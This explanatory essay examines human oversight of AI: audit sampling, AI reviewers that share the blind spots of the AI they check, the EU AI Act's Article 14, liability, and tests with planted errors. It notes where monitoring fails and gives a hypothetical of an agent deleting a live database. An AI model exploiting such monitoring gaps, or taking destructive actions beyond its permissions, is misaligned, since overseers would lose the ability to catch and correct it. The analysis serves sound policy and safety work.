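Sampling can show that something is wrong, but it corrects very few errors directly. If an agent handles 96,000 cases with an error rate of 1%, it makes 960 errors, and a sample of 299 contains about three of them. Those three can be enough if they reveal a common cause, such as an outdated refund policy, and the shop can go back and correct the other cases.

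Auditing a random sample of actions isn't enough to protect against rare and irreversible harm. Suppose an agent deletes a live database once in 100,000 actions. A random sample of 299 actions has about a 0.3% chance of including the deletion, and the database would already be gone by the time an auditor found it. Firms need safeguards in place beforehand, such as required human approval, a backup, or permissions that prevent the agent from deleting the database.

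Auditors can improve their chances of finding errors by first checking cases where problems are likely, such as unusually large refunds, while still choosing some of the sample at random.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing the overseers' understanding as well as the work. In a comprehension audit, an independent expert chooses a piece of AI research and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on that research. If people could not explain a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they could not explain. If they could not explain 5% of it, the same chance would take 90 audits.

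The audits that Bodkin and colleagues describe would count against a company that keeps reviewers only for show, but no AI company has tried them yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition between companies might weaken the audits, and they think the best protection would be an outside requirement that applies to all of the companies.

### Can another AI do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer can keep up with any amount of output, and the automated check on Claude Code caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But AI reviewers may be less useful for judging the quality of work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 code changes and found that projects accepted 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Of 98 rejected changes that only AI had reviewed, most had received comments that were largely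 noise. AI reviewers may not have caused the difference in acceptance, since people may choose to review the changes they most want. Newer models may also do better.

A larger concern is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI it reviews. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and one AI reviewer catches 90 of them. A second reviewer that is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes would catch nine of the remaining ten. If it misses the same errors as the first, it would catch none, and all ten would pass both reviews. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI verification can create false confidence in this way. A firm can check for shared mistakes by having people audit a random sample of the work that both reviewers approved.

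### Which forms still need practised experts?

The need for expertise depends on what the overseer has to recognise.

| Form of oversight | What the person needs to know | Need for practised experts |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | What the organisation can't afford to lose, and how things could go wrong | Some, mainly when writing or changing the limits |
| Approving plans | What the work is for, and who depends on it | Moderate: knowledge of the subject matters more than speed at the task |
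| Auditing samples | What a correct result looks like | High, but for few people |
| Supervising AI reviewers | What the reviewers tend to miss | High, but for few people |

Someone who has never processed a refund could sensibly cap refunds at $200, but might approve every case in an audit sample because the agent's mistakes look plausible. An expert who no longer practises may also miss such mistakes, so auditors need to keep doing some of the work they audit.

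A company may need only two or three such auditors where it once employed a hundred people, which makes it harder to train their successors. The hundred learned by doing work that customers paid for, whereas a trainee auditor may have to practise on cases that an AI could handle more cheaply. Catalini and colleagues suggest using AI to create realistic practice cases, which could speed up learning, although, like Bainbridge's simulators, these would leave out faults that nobody foresaw. A firm that pays for the practice may also lose the trained auditor to a rival that does not.

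## Can law keep a capable person in the loop?

A firm that pays for careful overseers is harder to undercut if the law makes its rivals pay for them too. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used to select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 sets out what this oversight involves.

### What Article 14 requires

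The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. The table paraphrases the European Commission's official copy of *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026.

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with a suitable interface |
| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
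| 3 | The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both |
| 4 | The system must enable its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate |
| 5 | Before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm it |

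The five abilities in paragraph 4 cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Self-control |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
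| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Causal power |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Causal power |

Nothing on the list concerns the overseer's intentions. A reviewer with a daily quota could have all five abilities and still have good reason to approve everything.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, training about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a manual warns about automation bias, but not whether a caseworker remembers the warning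 while working.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A benefits office might therefore give a well-trained caseworker 30 seconds for each claim. A regulator could argue that this is not the "necessary support", but would have no legal minimum to cite.

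Paragraph 5, the most specific rule, requires two separate checks of a face recognition match. Two reviewers who each miss half of all false matches would together miss a quarter, as long as their mistakes were unrelated. Skitka and colleagues' two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so it matters that the checks are separate. But the EU or a member state can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where governments have the most use for face recognition.

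### When do these duties apply?

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law in July, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
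| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems also covers later copies of the same model. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without complying with Article 14. Frequent updates might end the exemption sooner, depending on which changes count as significant.

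The July regulation also relaxed some duties. Employers must support their staff's "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission can limit Article 14 for some products if other safety laws protect people equally well.

Official guidance is incomplete. The Commission released draft guidelines on 19 May, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14.

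Technical standards may end up mattering more than the guidelines. The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it complies with the law unless they can prove otherwise.

DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on human oversight in August as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft covers reaction time, overload, cases where nobody could intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. If the final version requires providers to measure how many errors overseers catch, it will supply the test that Article 14 lacks. If it allows a written assessment instead, providers could gain the presumption without showing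 that overseers catch errors.

### Do oversight rules assume abilities that people lack?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks most oversight rules rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a nominal person |
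| Insist that people keep their discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual components do little good or are very hard to achieve |

Green cites police in London who judged matches from a face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

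Green's second objection, based on this evidence, is that oversight rules do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the official can't correct the software's errors, the public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested part of this argument in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own biases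 still affected the outcomes. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Rejecting one qualified woman could be an honest judgment, and a pattern of rejecting most of them is easier to find by auditing many decisions. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on case-by-case reviewers to stop discrimination, but weaker evidence against relying on them to catch errors visible in one file, such as a holiday payment counted as regular wages.

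Today's evidence doesn't fully support Green's conclusion that people can't reliably perform any of the oversight functions in these policies. Child welfare staff in one study he cites overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and people managing inventory with a language model did better than people or the model alone. Green also uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment of a decision, so his objection doesn't apply to audits or limits on what a system may do.

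His remedy allows for these exceptions. Before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. It would also have to show evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

This would change an agency's incentives, because a nominal overseer would no longer be enough to get permission. The benefits office described earlier could submit its month-long test with planted errors, while an office with no results would have to keep working without the AI. But Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms often predict more accurately than officials, so waiting for proof can leave worse decisions in place. A single test before launch would also miss any later decline in attention or skill,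 so agencies would need to repeat it. The proposal covers only governments, so it would not restrain a private firm whose rivals are cutting their reviewers' time.

The EU has at least partly closed one of the loopholes that Green describes. Its data protection law restricts significant decisions made "solely" by a machine, which gives companies a reason to add a person who oversees the decision in name only. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines for the AI Act make clear that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. A company therefore can't escape the Act by adding a person, though it might still add a nominal one to comply.

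### Who takes the blame?

That nominal person can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

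One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew stalled the aircraft. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that this drew attention away from the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying manually before they had to take over in a confusing emergency.

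A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits the same description. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and done too little about complacency. The company had recently gone from two operators per car to one. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

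The operator bore some blame, since she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a long, dull monitoring task, the kind where attention predictably fails, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed. Elish argues from cases like these, which show how blame can shift but not how often it does.

Oversight laws could make this worse by ensuring that there is always someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm that they have no ability to prevent. The AI Act helps by placing its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a caseworker who approved a bad decision after 30 seconds of review.

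### The second pilot

A rule can keep people in their roles for decades despite pressure to cut costs, as it has in airline cockpits. European and US rules require at least two pilots on airliners, and long flights carry three or four so that some can rest. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would allow airlines to operate many long flights with only two pilots.

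A 2025 European Union Aviation Safety Agency study of this idea concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. A pilot flying alone might fall ill or doze off, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. Toilet breaks would also be a problem, and the resting pilot would be groggy if woken in an emergency.

Because the two-pilot rule applies to every airline, none can undercut its rivals by flying with one pilot. Anyone who wants to remove the second pilot has to prove that doing so is safe. Under most AI rules, critics instead have to show that giving a reviewer too little time is dangerous.

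Several things keep the second pilot from being a pilot in name only. One pilot flies while the other monitors. Airlines regularly test both in simulators, where instructors give them failures to handle. Both pilots also have an interest in landing safely.

An AI reviewer may have none of these. An inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit, but counting the reviewers in an office doesn't show whether they read the files. A hundred or more passengers share the cost of a second pilot, whereas if a person must examine every benefits claim, each claim adds to the cost.

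Such rules also last only while regulators believe the person is needed. Airliners once carried a flight engineer in addition to two pilots. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared. Still, the law made the industry argue for the change in public before removing anyone.

### Making firms pay for errors

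Liability instead makes firms pay for the harm they cause and leaves them to decide how to prevent it. The accounting firm in the earlier example could save $80,000 by dismissing the accountant who checks its AI, but would lose $50,000 in profit. If the extra mistakes would also cost its clients $60,000 in penalties, the total harm would be $110,000. Without liability, the firm would bear only $50,000 of that harm, so it would dismiss the accountant.

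The firm would keep the accountant if it expected to pay more than half of its clients' losses. At exactly half, dismissal would cost it $50,000 plus half of $60,000, or $80,000, the same as keeping the accountant. If clients recover only a tenth of their losses, because few of them trace the penalties to the firm, dismissal costs $56,000 and remains the cheaper choice. Liability therefore gives firms the least incentive to keep a capable person where errors are hard to detect.

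The type of liability also matters. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts accept an accountant's signature as evidence of care, the rule rewards firms for keeping an accountant who signs without checking. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was, so a signature without a check does not reduce its liability.

The EU has extended strict liability to software, including AI, for products sold after 9 December 2026. The rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as a tax penalty or a refused benefit. They apply mainly to companies that make products, not firms that use them. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault.

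Where liability claims succeed, they change how much a competitor gains by removing people, much as a tax on automation would. But liability rewards firms for reducing errors, whether or not a person is involved. If a second AI catches more mistakes than the accountant does, a liable firm will buy the second AI.

### Testing overseers by law

A regulator could instead require overseers to show that they find errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. One way to assess it is to plant errors for overseers to find, and simulator checks for pilots show that a regulated industry can accept regular tests of this kind.

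Suppose the law required reviewers at a benefits office to catch at least half of all serious errors. If they caught 59 of 100 planted errors, the office could be about 95% confident that their true rate was above half. Reviewers who performed like the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts would catch about 14, so a firm with reviewers in name only would have almost no chance of passing. It would have to give them more time, train them better or stop using the system. Careful firms would be at less of a disadvantage because their rivals would face the same test.

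To work, the test must also count correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting every claim. An outside body should choose the errors, since a firm could choose obvious ones. It should also test people during ordinary work, because people can concentrate for an hour when they know an examiner is watching.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what the test should measure. Many firms could pass a test of how many errors the whole process catches with an automated check and no person, while a test of the person alone might make firms keep skilled reviewers who find nothing the automated check would miss. A better measure might be how many of the errors that get past the automated checks are caught by people. In Anthropic's study, people caught 6 of 116 such errors. Such a result would give a regulator good reason to move the person to a different part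 of the process instead of requiring more approvals.

### Scoring the person and the AI together

Developers compete for high scores on benchmarks, nearly all of which test an AI working alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this steers the industry towards replacing people, and that researchers should also score people and AI working together. They would measure the quality of the result, what the person learns, whether the person relies on the AI appropriately, and how well the two recover from mistakes. They cite research by Bansal and others showing that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the team do worse, because people find its errors harder to predict.

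Recruiting people for tests takes much longer than running a model on a fixed set of questions, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would test every model alone, use AI simulations of people to compare designs quickly, and save tests with real people for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show too little bias and fatigue. Bias and fatigue cause many of the errors that overseers miss, so tests of overseers would need real people from the start.

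A joint score changes what developers compete for only if buyers care about it. A hospital that plans to keep its radiologists has good reason to choose the software that works best with them. A company that plans to run the software alone can ignore the score, and if the AI does better alone than with a person, the benchmark gives the company evidence for removing people. A developer would gain little by adding a nominal person to the test, because someone who approved everything would not change the score. Public authorities could give the scores more weight by using them to decide which systems to buy, provided the people in the tests had as little time per case as the authorities' own staff.
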